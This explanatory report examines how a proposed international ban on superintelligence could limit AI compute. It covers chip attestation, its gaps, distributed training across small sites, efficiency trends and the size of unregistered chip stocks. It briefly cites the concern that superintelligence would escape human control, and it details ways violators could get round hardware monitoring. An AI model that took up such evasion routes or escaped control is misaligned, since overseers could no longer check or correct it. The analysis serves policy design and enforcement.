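# Hardware beyond the reach of attestation: offline machines, old devices, FPGAs and self-made chips under a ban on superintelligence

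## What does attestation do, and which hardware can it not reach?

Artificial superintelligence is AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Some researchers, including the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape human control, and they want governments to ban building one until the danger has passed. Their proposals work mainly by limiting compute, or computing power, which can refer to either the speed of chips or the total number of operations used for a task. One way to enforce such a limit is remote attestation, in which a device sends a distant verifier a signed message that proves what the device is and what software it runs.

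Attestation works only on hardware that was built for it and is connected to whoever is checking. It cannot reach old devices, machines kept off every network, or chips from makers who ignore the rule, and it only partly covers reprogrammable chips. The more compute this hardware provides, the less a ban can rely on attestation.

### Why limit compute

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why regulators look to the hardware behind that computation. Outsiders can detect large training runs because they need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Governments can deny a buyer advanced chips. And a run's operations can be counted, which gives a rough measure of how capable the model is likely to be. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying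 Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy them.

AI chips also come from only a few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed treaty, Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML makes. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure that O'Gara and colleagues cite, so a rule aimed at them would leave nearly all electronics unaffected.

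*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, distinguishes two ways of using this leverage. Governments can control where AI hardware goes, or they can have makers change its design. Attestation depends on design. Where it fails, governments enforcing a ban have to control the hardware itself.

### A draft ban and a managed slowdown

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at MIRI, is the most detailed draft of a ban. The United States and China would lead the agreement and press other states to join. It would limit training by total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

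| Training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues wanted a margin because algorithms improve every year and get more capability from the same compute, which is also why the draft restricts research on them. Existing models have a separate limit because developers have already published many of them. A treaty cannot recall those copies, but it can forbid heavy retraining.

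A companion rule covers hardware, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing rate of an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip introduced in 2022 that performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a declared facility within 120 days and be registered with its location, chip types and serial numbers. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or share a workload. Smaller clusters could stay where they are, unmonitored. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to fit the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

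This draft does not depend on attestation. It argues that today's chips have too few security features, and that gathering chips into inspected buildings is the only feasible option short of destroying them. It treats remote control of chips as a later improvement that could let owners keep hardware where it is. The ban is meant to be temporary, lasting until, among other conditions, research on keeping AI aligned with human interests has had years of demonstrated success.

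The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), usually called Plan A, is a scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a "verified slowdown" (quoted in Axios' *First look*, 2026). In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains that both governments take joint control of chip supply, move existing chips to sites that each side can audit, and raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step. Plan A is a managed slowdown rather than a ban, but designers of a ban can use the project's detailed estimates of untracked compute, including the roughly 1.5% of existing chips that it expects a search to miss.

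### One attestation, step by step

The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a reference document for internet engineers, gives the standard terms for attestation. The device, called the attester, sends a message called the evidence. A verifier appraises the evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. Under a ban, the relying party would be the overseer.

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how this works on a real H100. They intercepted the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared it with patents and public documents. The sequence below adds two details from other papers.

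1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key into the chip. The key is unique and unchangeable, and only a dedicated security processor inside the chip can use it. Nvidia also signs a certificate that identifies the chip as genuine. The key and the fixed start-up code together are the root of trust, the part on which everything later rests.
2. At start-up the fixed code runs first and checks that the next layer of firmware, the chip's built-in software, carries Nvidia's signature. The chip also measures the firmware, which means computing a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It mixes these fingerprints with its secret to produce a second key, the attestation key.
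3. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a fresh value for this one exchange. Without it, as *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) explains, a corrupted machine could pass by repeating an answer from before the corruption.
4. The chip replies with a report that holds up to 64 fingerprints of its firmware and settings. The report also includes the nonce, according to *EnclaveX* (2026), and the chip signs the whole with the attestation key.
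5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key up to Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of them. It checks the signature on the report. Then it compares every fingerprint with a "golden" list of approved values, also from Nvidia. A single mismatch means failure.

A successful check shows that a genuine chip started with approved firmware and answered just now, but not how many operations it has performed since starting, which is the number that matters for a ban. The approved firmware would therefore have to include a trustworthy meter and put its readings in the signed report. O'Gara and colleagues describe such a scheme. Ansari rates it as still needing research because the H100's existing operation counters were built for debugging and firmware can access them. Verifying location would also require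 an addition, and the usual proposal is to time the chip's replies to servers at known places, since no signal travels faster than light.

A deeper problem is that Nvidia designed this system for cloud customers who distrust the company running the machine. Under a ban, the suspect may be the chip's owner, who has physical access to it and years to study it. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's security model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, and O'Gara and colleagues treat physical tampering as an open problem. Ansari finds a substantial but shrinking gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a hostile state, and argues for a more modest standard, borrowed from nuclear inspection, that tampering should leave traces even if nothing can prevent it.

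The older objection about missing multi-chip support has weakened. Gu and colleagues could test only one chip at a time, and as late as April 2026 Ansari called the lack of multi-chip support the central limitation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, on which encryption also covers the links between chips and a remote party can verify the whole setup.

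### Three conditions, and the hardware that fails them

The procedure depends on three things that cryptography cannot supply. Steps 1 and 2 need a root of trust inside the device. The challenge and the reply need a channel to the verifier. Finally, the manufacturer has to obey the mandate, because it supplies the key, the certificates, the firmware signatures and the golden list.

| Hardware | Root of trust | Channel to verifier | Obedient maker |
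|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chip made under a mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legacy stock | Absent, or present without the required firmware | Usually possible | Not bound when it sold the device |
| Offline machine | Possible | No | Possible |
| Self-made chip, or chip from a state outside the agreement | None that the overseer can trust | Possible | No |
| FPGA | Possible | Possible | Possible, but the owner chooses the circuit |

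Legacy stock means devices sold before a mandate takes effect. Nvidia's attestation system starts with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and no update can burn a key into an older chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that the mechanism also requires data-centre parts, which excludes even consumer graphics cards from the newer Blackwell generation.

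Chips that already hold a key are a more hopeful case. O'Gara and colleagues think firmware or driver updates could deliver some of the necessary functions, and Scher and colleagues guess that a retrofit might take one to two years if authorities already know where the chips are. That condition is crucial because an owner whom nobody has located can decline the update. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring household computers is possible, and they consider it morally undesirable even if it is.

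Remote attestation does not work on an offline machine, even one with a flawless root of trust, because the machine cannot receive the overseer's challenge or send a reply. From a distance, the overseer cannot distinguish a working offline machine from one that is broken or switched off. An inspector could carry the challenge to the machine by hand, but would need to know where the machine is and have the right to enter. This would be physical inspection, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as possible immediately, given access to the sites.

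Attestation depends on the chipmaker's cooperation, so it doesn't reliably cover chips from a workshop or from a state outside the agreement. A workshop can leave the feature out, and a state can build good attestation into its chips but keep the root key for itself, so that only its own officials trust the signatures. This gap is small as long as few factories can make advanced chips. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants, as of 2023, for chips below 14 nanometres (a smaller number means denser and more efficient circuits).

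The same problem exists in a milder form between parties to an agreement. If the chips are Nvidia's, Chinese inspectors have to trust an American company's keys and its closed firmware, some of whose workings Gu and colleagues could only infer. Ansari reports that one remedy in the literature is to base the root of trust on open designs that any party can examine.

FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays) are chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure after purchase. An FPGA could meet all three conditions without revealing what circuit it is running. Its report might prove that the chip is genuine and its firmware approved, whether the owner has configured the rest as an AI accelerator or a radio receiver. The chip could also fingerprint the loaded circuit, but a fingerprint helps only if the circuit is on an approved list, and people buy FPGAs to run their own circuits. The overseer would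 have to approve every design or accept that some remain unknown. The draft by Scher and colleagues defines AI chips in a way that can include hardware owners can effectively repurpose for AI, so FPGAs could fall under its rules, but the definition doesn't help the overseer see which circuit is loaded.

### Mandates that report and mandates that stop

How much these failures matter depends on what a device does when it gets no approval. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish mechanisms that give an overseer information from mechanisms that enforce a limit. A reporting mandate requires the device to send signed statements about its firmware, workload or location. If the statements stop, the overseer has grounds for suspicion and perhaps for an inspection, but the chip keeps computing at full speed.

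Under a stopping mandate, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence, a cryptographic permit that runs out after a set amount of computation. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal performance. In another, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each switch off a piece of essential circuitry. 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. Other versions cap the number of chips that may connect to one another. Plan A also ends in a stopping mandate. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists software that would let either the US or the Chinese government halt the chips in data centres at any time, with cruder kill switches until it is ready.

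The choice matters most for offline machines. An owner who disconnects a machine under a reporting mandate loses only the overseer's confidence, whereas under a stopping mandate the machine eventually stops working unless someone brings it a new licence. A stopping mandate doesn't affect old chips that contain no lock, or chips whose maker never installed one. States may also refuse to accept the power it creates. Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement political, because whoever controls the licences has power over every country that depends on the chips, and nobody has yet designed in detail a way to share that control.

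Neither kind of mandate could take full effect soon. Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, estimates that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On those figures, a programme that started at the end of 2026 would reach wide coverage between 2032 and 2034. Every chip sold without the required functions in the meantime would add to the legacy stock.

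## How much computing power would it take to break the ban, and could small machines supply it?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Hardware beyond the reach of attestation threatens that ceiling only if someone can get that much work out of it in a reasonable time. One multiplication gives the answer for any collection of machines:

compute obtained = number of devices × peak rate × share of the peak used × time

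A chip's peak rate is the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. During training, chips wait for data from memory or from one another, so a well-run cluster achieves around 40% of its peak.

### What one small site can do

The largest cluster the draft leaves unregistered has the computing power of 16 H100s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a MIRI study of the draft's weak points, puts the combined peak at 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP per second, or roughly 2 × 10^23 a year, and needs about five years to reach the ceiling.

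A consumer machine might use Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, the company's fastest gaming card when it came out in 2022. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) gives its rate as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second. At 40% use, one card performs about 10^21 FLOP a year. Its 2025 successor, the RTX 5090, is only about a quarter faster.

| Limit in the draft agreement | 16 H100s | One RTX 4090 |
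|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP: reporting begins | 18 days | 10 years |
| 10^23 FLOP: ceiling for further training of an existing model | 6 months | 95 years |
| 10^24 FLOP: ceiling for a new model | 5 years | 950 years |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues' figure of two years is based on 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's rate, and on the chip running at a slightly higher share of its peak speed. Gaming cards also have special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, the main operation in training. A commenter on Byrnes's essay puts the RTX 4090's peak for that operation at up to 10^15 FLOP per second. Even with that peak, a single card would need about 80 years.

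Five years is longer than a developer would sensibly spend on one model. Rahman uses a rule from the research group Epoch AI, which reasons that if a run drags on, somebody who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. The longest run worth doing is

T = 1 / (growth in hardware + growth in software + growth in spending)

where each term is a continuous yearly growth rate. Rahman's figures for today are 37% a year for chip performance per dollar, threefold for training methods and 3.5-fold for spending, which make T about four and a half months. Under the draft treaty Rahman assumes 6%, 50% and 3%, and T rises to about two years. A ban that slows progress therefore gives violators more time, since nobody overtakes them. Inspectors and informants get more time too, and Rahman expects this to push violators back towards shorter runs.

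A site with 16 H100s running at 40% utilization would perform about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in two years, a little under half the ceiling. Under Scher and colleagues' more generous assumptions, it would just reach the ceiling. The registration limit is therefore about right for a single site.

### Memory as a second limit

A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The machines that train it must hold all of them in fast memory, along with several working values for each. On Rahman's figures, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters, or roughly one billion for every 14 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, enough for about 1.7 billion parameters, and an RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes.

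A small model can make good use of only a limited amount of training. Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. In 2022, DeepMind researchers working on a model called Chinchilla found that a fixed amount of compute produces the best model at around 20 tokens per parameter. For 1.7 billion parameters, that comes to 3.5 × 10^20 FLOP, which one RTX 4090 performs in about four months. Further training would still improve the model, but by less and less. The same compute would produce a better model if used to train a larger one, but the card cannot hold it.

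The same arithmetic gives about 91 billion parameters for a run of 10^24 FLOP. So a site with 16 H100s has just enough memory for the largest run the draft permits, while a gaming card runs out of memory at almost 3,000 times less training compute. This is one reason to consider memory as well as speed when deciding which clusters to register, as Rahman proposes.

### Why pooled machines do less useful work

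According to the formula, a thousand cards do a thousand times the work of one. This is roughly true inside a data centre, but much less true of distributed training, in which machines at many sites train one model together over ordinary networks.

Slow links are the most obvious difficulty. In ordinary training, each chip works on its own batch of text, and all the chips combine their results after every step. For a model of 91 billion parameters, at two bytes each, this means sending about 180 gigabytes per step. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second carries that in under four seconds, but a household connection of 100 megabits per second takes about four hours. At that rate, ten thousand steps would take more than four years in transmission alone.

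The usual remedy is to communicate less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites average their changes. The sites can also compress what they send. Rahman estimates that the longer gaps between exchanges waste 2–10% of the compute and compression about 1%.

Averaging the copies causes a larger loss of compute. Copies that train on different text develop different weights, and averaging two of them may produce a model that performs worse than either. In the runs that Rahman models, between 15% and 90% of the compute remains effective after this loss, with the lowest shares for small models and large numbers of copies.

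Limited memory makes training even less efficient. If every site holds a complete copy of the model, the model must fit in one site's memory, so the operator ends up training a small model for far too long. The operator can instead split the model across several sites, but those sites must then pass intermediate results to each other over the slow links, which also wastes compute.

Rahman combines these losses in two factors:

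useful compute = compute obtained × η × χ

Here η (eta) is the share of the computation that remains useful despite slow links and copies of the model drifting apart, and χ (chi) is a further multiplier that accounts for the model being the wrong size. If η were 0.5 and χ were 0.6, for example, a network that performed 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that a single cluster could have trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Rahman estimates that distributed training at the 10^25 scale over household-speed connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. A violator with no lawful alternative might accept that, though a company competing on price would not.

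As of Rahman's May 2026 survey, the largest published DiLoCo-type run was Covenant-72B. Its participants trained a 72.7-billion-parameter model over the internet, using 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Their machines spent 94.5% of the time computing rather than waiting, and the model matched Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023.

| Compared with | Training compute | Covenant-72B as a share |
|---|---|---|
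| Ceiling in the draft agreement | 10^24 FLOP | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.7% |

Covenant-72B is tiny compared with frontier models, but it used almost half the prohibited amount of computing power and 48 times the amount at which the draft requires a report.

Rahman concludes from a simulation that training runs above every existing or proposed threshold look feasible on clusters that each stay below the registration limit. Rahman fitted the simulation's main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 model copies, then extrapolated by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. Some assumptions favour the violator,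 such as an unlimited supply of good training text. Others were too cautious, and Rahman revised the simulator after Covenant-72B did better than predicted.

The study applies less to household hardware, because Rahman assumes sites full of data-centre chips, each with enough memory for a large model. With gaming cards, the operator would have to split the model into dozens of pieces or train a very small one, and the losses would be greater. Data-centre chips spread over many small sites are a bigger worry for a ban than household hardware.

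These methods will probably keep improving because developers have lawful uses for them, such as getting around limits on local power supply. Rahman cites work by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, who judged it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres with 4,800 kilometres of fibre into one system drawing 10 gigawatts. A newer version of DiLoCo also keeps working when machines fail and can use a mix of chip types, features that data-centre operators would want anyway.

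### How fast the requirement falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability that a given amount of compute yields. As it rises, a fixed ceiling permits better and better models.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year. New models soon score close to 100% on any single test, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale. A model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. This lets them compare models that never took the same test. They describe their result as higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

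Other estimates are lower. Rahman uses an earlier study's figure of threefold a year as today's rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines four estimates into one of about 2.5-fold. Its preferred single estimate, 3.2-fold, is for a slightly different quantity, the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science.

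All these figures apply to a world in which thousands of researchers publish freely and test ideas on large clusters. The draft agreement would restrict that research. Rahman's figure of 50% a year for progress under the agreement came from correspondence with its drafters. It is an assumption about how well the restrictions would work, and nobody has observed such a regime.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until a 10^26 FLOP result needs only 10^24 | Compute needed in five years for what takes 10^24 FLOP today |
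|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10^20 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^21 |
| 2.5-fold | 5 years | 10^22 |
| 1.5-fold (assumed under the treaty) | 11 years | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The middle column starts from 10^26 FLOP, a round figure somewhat above Epoch AI's estimates, cited by Rahman, of the training compute for GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25 FLOP) and GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25). Both models exceed the ban's ceiling by a factor of less than 100, and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as in California's SB 53, would not cover either model on training compute alone.

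Extrapolation probably overstates what small machines gain, because some improvements work only at large scale. Better methods also do not necessarily reduce the memory a model needs. Still, the difference between sixfold and 1.5-fold is so large that restrictions on research matter to the ban about as much as restrictions on hardware.

Governments could lower the ceiling as methods improve, but this gets harder every year. At 50% a year, efficiency grows 58-fold in ten years. To keep the same margin, the ceiling would have to drop from 10^24 to about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, and the registration limit from 16 H100s to about a quarter of one. Three or four RTX 4090s compute at that rate, so a rule that first covered small data centres would eventually cover gaming computers.

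### Running a model that already exists

The ceilings above apply to training. Running a finished model takes far less compute. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so one the size of Covenant-72B needs 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP to produce a million tokens, the length of several novels. That is about one three-millionth of the compute used to train it. An RTX 4090 working at 40% of its peak could do this in little more than an hour if the model fitted into its memory, but at two bytes per parameter the model would take up about 145 gigabytes, six times what the card has. Storing the parameters less precisely makes a model smaller but reduces its quality somewhat.

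A limit on training compute doesn't affect models that anyone can already download. The owner of an offline machine can keep running one for as long as the hardware lasts. The model's capability isn't entirely fixed, because research cited by Rahman shows that developers can make up for less training by using more compute each time the model answers.

Retraining a strong public model would break the ban with less hardware, time and coordination than training a new one. The computing limit for retraining is a tenth of the limit for new models, and a site with 16 H100s would reach it in about six months. Rahman also considers retraining easier to spread across sites than the original training. This advantage grows with every capable model that developers publish before the ban begins.

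### Could a new method need only modest hardware?

The estimates so far assume that superintelligence would come from gradual improvements to methods like today's. Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks a different method will produce it with very little hardware. If he is right, a ceiling near 10^24 FLOP would not protect anyone.

The argument starts from the human brain, which shows that human intelligence requires no more computing power than a brain uses. Byrnes's 2023 essay estimates that amount from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. Byrnes narrows the range to 10^13 to 10^14 and counts one operation per signal, while Carlsmith allowed up to 100. The result is at most 10^14 FLOP per second, about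 the rate of an RTX 4090.

Byrnes thinks the true figure might be another hundred times lower, because programmers who understood the brain's method would not need to imitate its cells. In the same way, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is far faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator. The card also seems to have enough memory. Byrnes estimates that a brain's learned information is at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which is around half of what the card holds. Overall, Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed.

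That estimate was for running an AI. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, extends the claim to training, guessing that one gaming card could train such a system from scratch, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Byrnes does not defend the guess there, but GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, allows a rough check. A thousandth of that model's estimated training compute is 2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the ban's ceiling. A brain that runs at 10^14 FLOP per second for 20 years performs 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about three times as much. Either amount would take one RTX 4090 decades, so training on a single card within about a year also depends on achieving much of the further hundredfold saving. Sixteen H100s could supply either amount in under four months.

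If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once someone had found the method, and knowing what every large data centre is doing would help governments only marginally. In an exchange that Byrnes quotes, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, saying he would not be surprised if people eventually fitted a human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995, though perhaps only after a hundred or a thousand years.

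The hardware estimate may be too low. The commenter on Byrnes's essay objects that graphics cards reach their highest rates only on dense blocks of numbers, whereas a brain's signals are sparse and scattered, so a card would do much less useful work than its peak rate suggests. Forecasters at the time also expected much higher requirements. On the prediction site Metaculus, the median forecast from 108 people was that an AI on a par with humans would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after it was first demonstrated. That is the rate of about 300 H100s, well above the registration limit.

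Plan A argues that a new design would rarely succeed suddenly at a small fraction of frontier compute. It notes that people have been thinking about brain-like designs for a long time without success, which suggests that the problem is hard. Byrnes's 2023 essay addresses a related objection, that the first version of any new method will be so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster. Efficient versions would come later, after the world had received some warning. Byrnes replies that most experiments are run on small clusters, and that a start-up or university group that found a much better method might develop it on the machines it already had.

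In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander expects new methods fairly soon but does not expect them to break the trend. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait for something will be about as long as the wait so far. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, so the rule implies a 50% chance of an equally important discovery within nine years and a 25% chance within three. He thinks the leading companies would quickly apply their full compute to any such discovery, and that progress would continue from wherever language models had stopped.

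A ban would change both halves of that argument. The rule implies a little over a 50% chance of a discovery on the scale of the transformer within ten years, roughly the length of Plan A's slowdown, and a nearly 40% chance of one on the scale of deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010. Restrictions on research should lower those odds, though by an unknown amount. If someone still made such a discovery, the leading companies could not legally scale it up. The ban would hold it back if the early version needed a huge cluster, but if it worked on small machines, the first to use it might be whoever was willing to break the law.

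Byrnes's case also depends partly on his belief that language models will never reach superintelligence. Alexander observes that more compute still seems to improve them. But a much more efficient method could exist whether or not language models reach superintelligence first, and capable language models might help someone find it. Money is also going into alternatives to language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes the work of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, on systems that predict abstract summaries of the world instead of individual words or pixels.

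The disagreement is mostly about when small hardware will be enough. Introducing Plan A on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, no agreement between distrustful states can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He expects this within a few decades and says that cheap measures could delay it, but that preventing it might take authoritarian-seeming controls or a general economic slowdown. *Plan A* would use the time before the agreement fails to make AI safe. It would also slow research on algorithms and let compute grow under supervision. Its suggestions for further work mention the opposite design, which would limit compute and leave algorithms freer, and call it easier to enforce. Under that design, however, the compute needed for a dangerous model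 would fall faster, so hardware too small to matter today would become dangerous sooner.

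## How much hardware is already outside any register?

No international register of AI chips exists, so strictly speaking all of today's hardware is outside one. An overseer could still start with chipmakers' accounts, which show roughly how many AI chips they have sold, and with the few large companies that own most of them. AI chips that have dropped out of the records through smuggling and resale would be harder to list, as would billions of consumer devices.

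### The stock in H100-equivalents

The most detailed public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which estimates the number of chips from financial data. For Nvidia, it splits the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. Epoch AI checked the result against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Its own estimates were 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

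The evidence for other makers is weaker. Epoch AI infers the number of Google's TPU chips from what Google pays Broadcom, which handles their production. It relies on outside analysts for Huawei, and it is least confident about Amazon.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate at 8-bit precision by that of an H100. A Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5, an older A100 as 0.32, and an H20, which Nvidia weakened for sale in China, as 0.15. The AI-chip rows below add up the quarterly estimates from 2022 to about October 2025.

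| Hardware | Devices (millions) | H100-equivalents (millions) | Basis | Root of trust fit for attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 1.0 | 0.32 (0.25–0.42) | Epoch AI | None, and no update can add one |
| Nvidia Hopper, including H20 and H800 | 5.9 | 4.6 (3.9–5.5) | Epoch AI | Yes, but needs new firmware to report usage |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 2.5 | 6.4 (5.5–7.5) | Epoch AI | Yes, but needs new firmware to report usage |
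| Google TPUs | 5.7 | 3.1 (2.2–4.1) | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 3.5 | 1.9 (no range) | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| AMD Instinct | 0.8 | 1.0 (0.7–1.4) | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| Huawei Ascend | 1.3 | 0.7 (0.6–0.9) | Epoch AI | Uncertain |
| **All AI chips** | **21** | **18 (15–22)** | Sum | |
| Consumer graphics cards | 200 | 2–8 | Assumption | No |
| Personal computers, without those cards | 1,500 | 1.5–3 | Assumption | Often, for start-up software only |
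| Game consoles | 150 | 1.2–2.4 | Assumption | Yes, for the maker's own purposes |
| Phones | 5,000 | 2.5–10 | Assumption | Usually, for start-up software only |
| **All consumer hardware** | | **7–23** | Sum | |

The ranges for AI chips are sums of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for each quarter, so they are somewhat too wide if errors in different quarters cancel out. The count leaves out chips that Nvidia sold before 2022, some lower-grade data-centre cards and the products of smaller designers. It also doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, though Epoch AI expects retirements to have little effect on the total because most of the stock is new. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives the total more cautiously, as over 15 million.

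Epoch AI does not count gaming cards, PCs, consoles or phones, so the consumer rows use round assumptions about how many devices are in use and how fast they are. A typical graphics card performs 10 trillion operations per second on its ordinary circuits and perhaps 40 trillion on those built for multiplying tables of numbers. The assumed speeds for the other rows are 1 to 2 trillion for a PC, 8 to 16 trillion for a console and 0.5 to 2 trillion for a phone. Any of these rows could be wrong by a factor of two.

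On paper, consumer hardware has roughly as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by late 2025, but AI capacity is growing much faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that total AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. That rate would put the stock at about 33 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and, if it has continued, near 50 million now. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, about two-thirds of all the TPU capacity in the table. Astral Codex Ten projects that, at current rates, consumer computing power will not double until the mid-2030s.

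### Which generations can attest

Hopper and Blackwell chips make up about 60% of the AI-chip total. Both generations contain the necessary key, and an update might add the missing usage meter to chips that the overseer can locate.

The A100 and its Chinese variant, the A800, can never attest by themselves. They account for less than 2% of the compute in the table, but at 40% utilization, a million of them could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 4,000 training runs at the ban's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's count does not include the A100s Nvidia sold in 2020 and 2021.

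The status of other AI chips is less clear, because the reconstruction by Gu and colleagues covers only Nvidia's system. This may not matter much for Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own data centres, so an overseer could ask for purchase records and inspect the buildings. With Huawei's chips, foreign inspectors would face the same problem that Chinese inspectors have with Nvidia's keys.

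Many consumer devices are better equipped for attestation than an A100. Phones, consoles and most recent PCs have a root of trust, which manufacturers use to block altered system software or pirated games. It can also help prove which operating system started. Manufacturers did not design it to count a graphics processor's operations, and a mandate to use it that way would intrude on billions of private devices.

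*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) names legacy hardware, along with civil liberties and attestation at very large scale, as a problem that any system of chip-level attestation must solve during the transition. One measure it lists is a cap on the compute available to workloads that cannot attest. An A100 cannot enforce such a cap on itself, so a data-centre operator or an inspector would have to enforce it.

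### AI chips that have left the records

At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI. That left roughly 5 million H100-equivalents with everyone else, including specialist cloud companies, other AI developers, governments, universities and most Chinese owners. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself.

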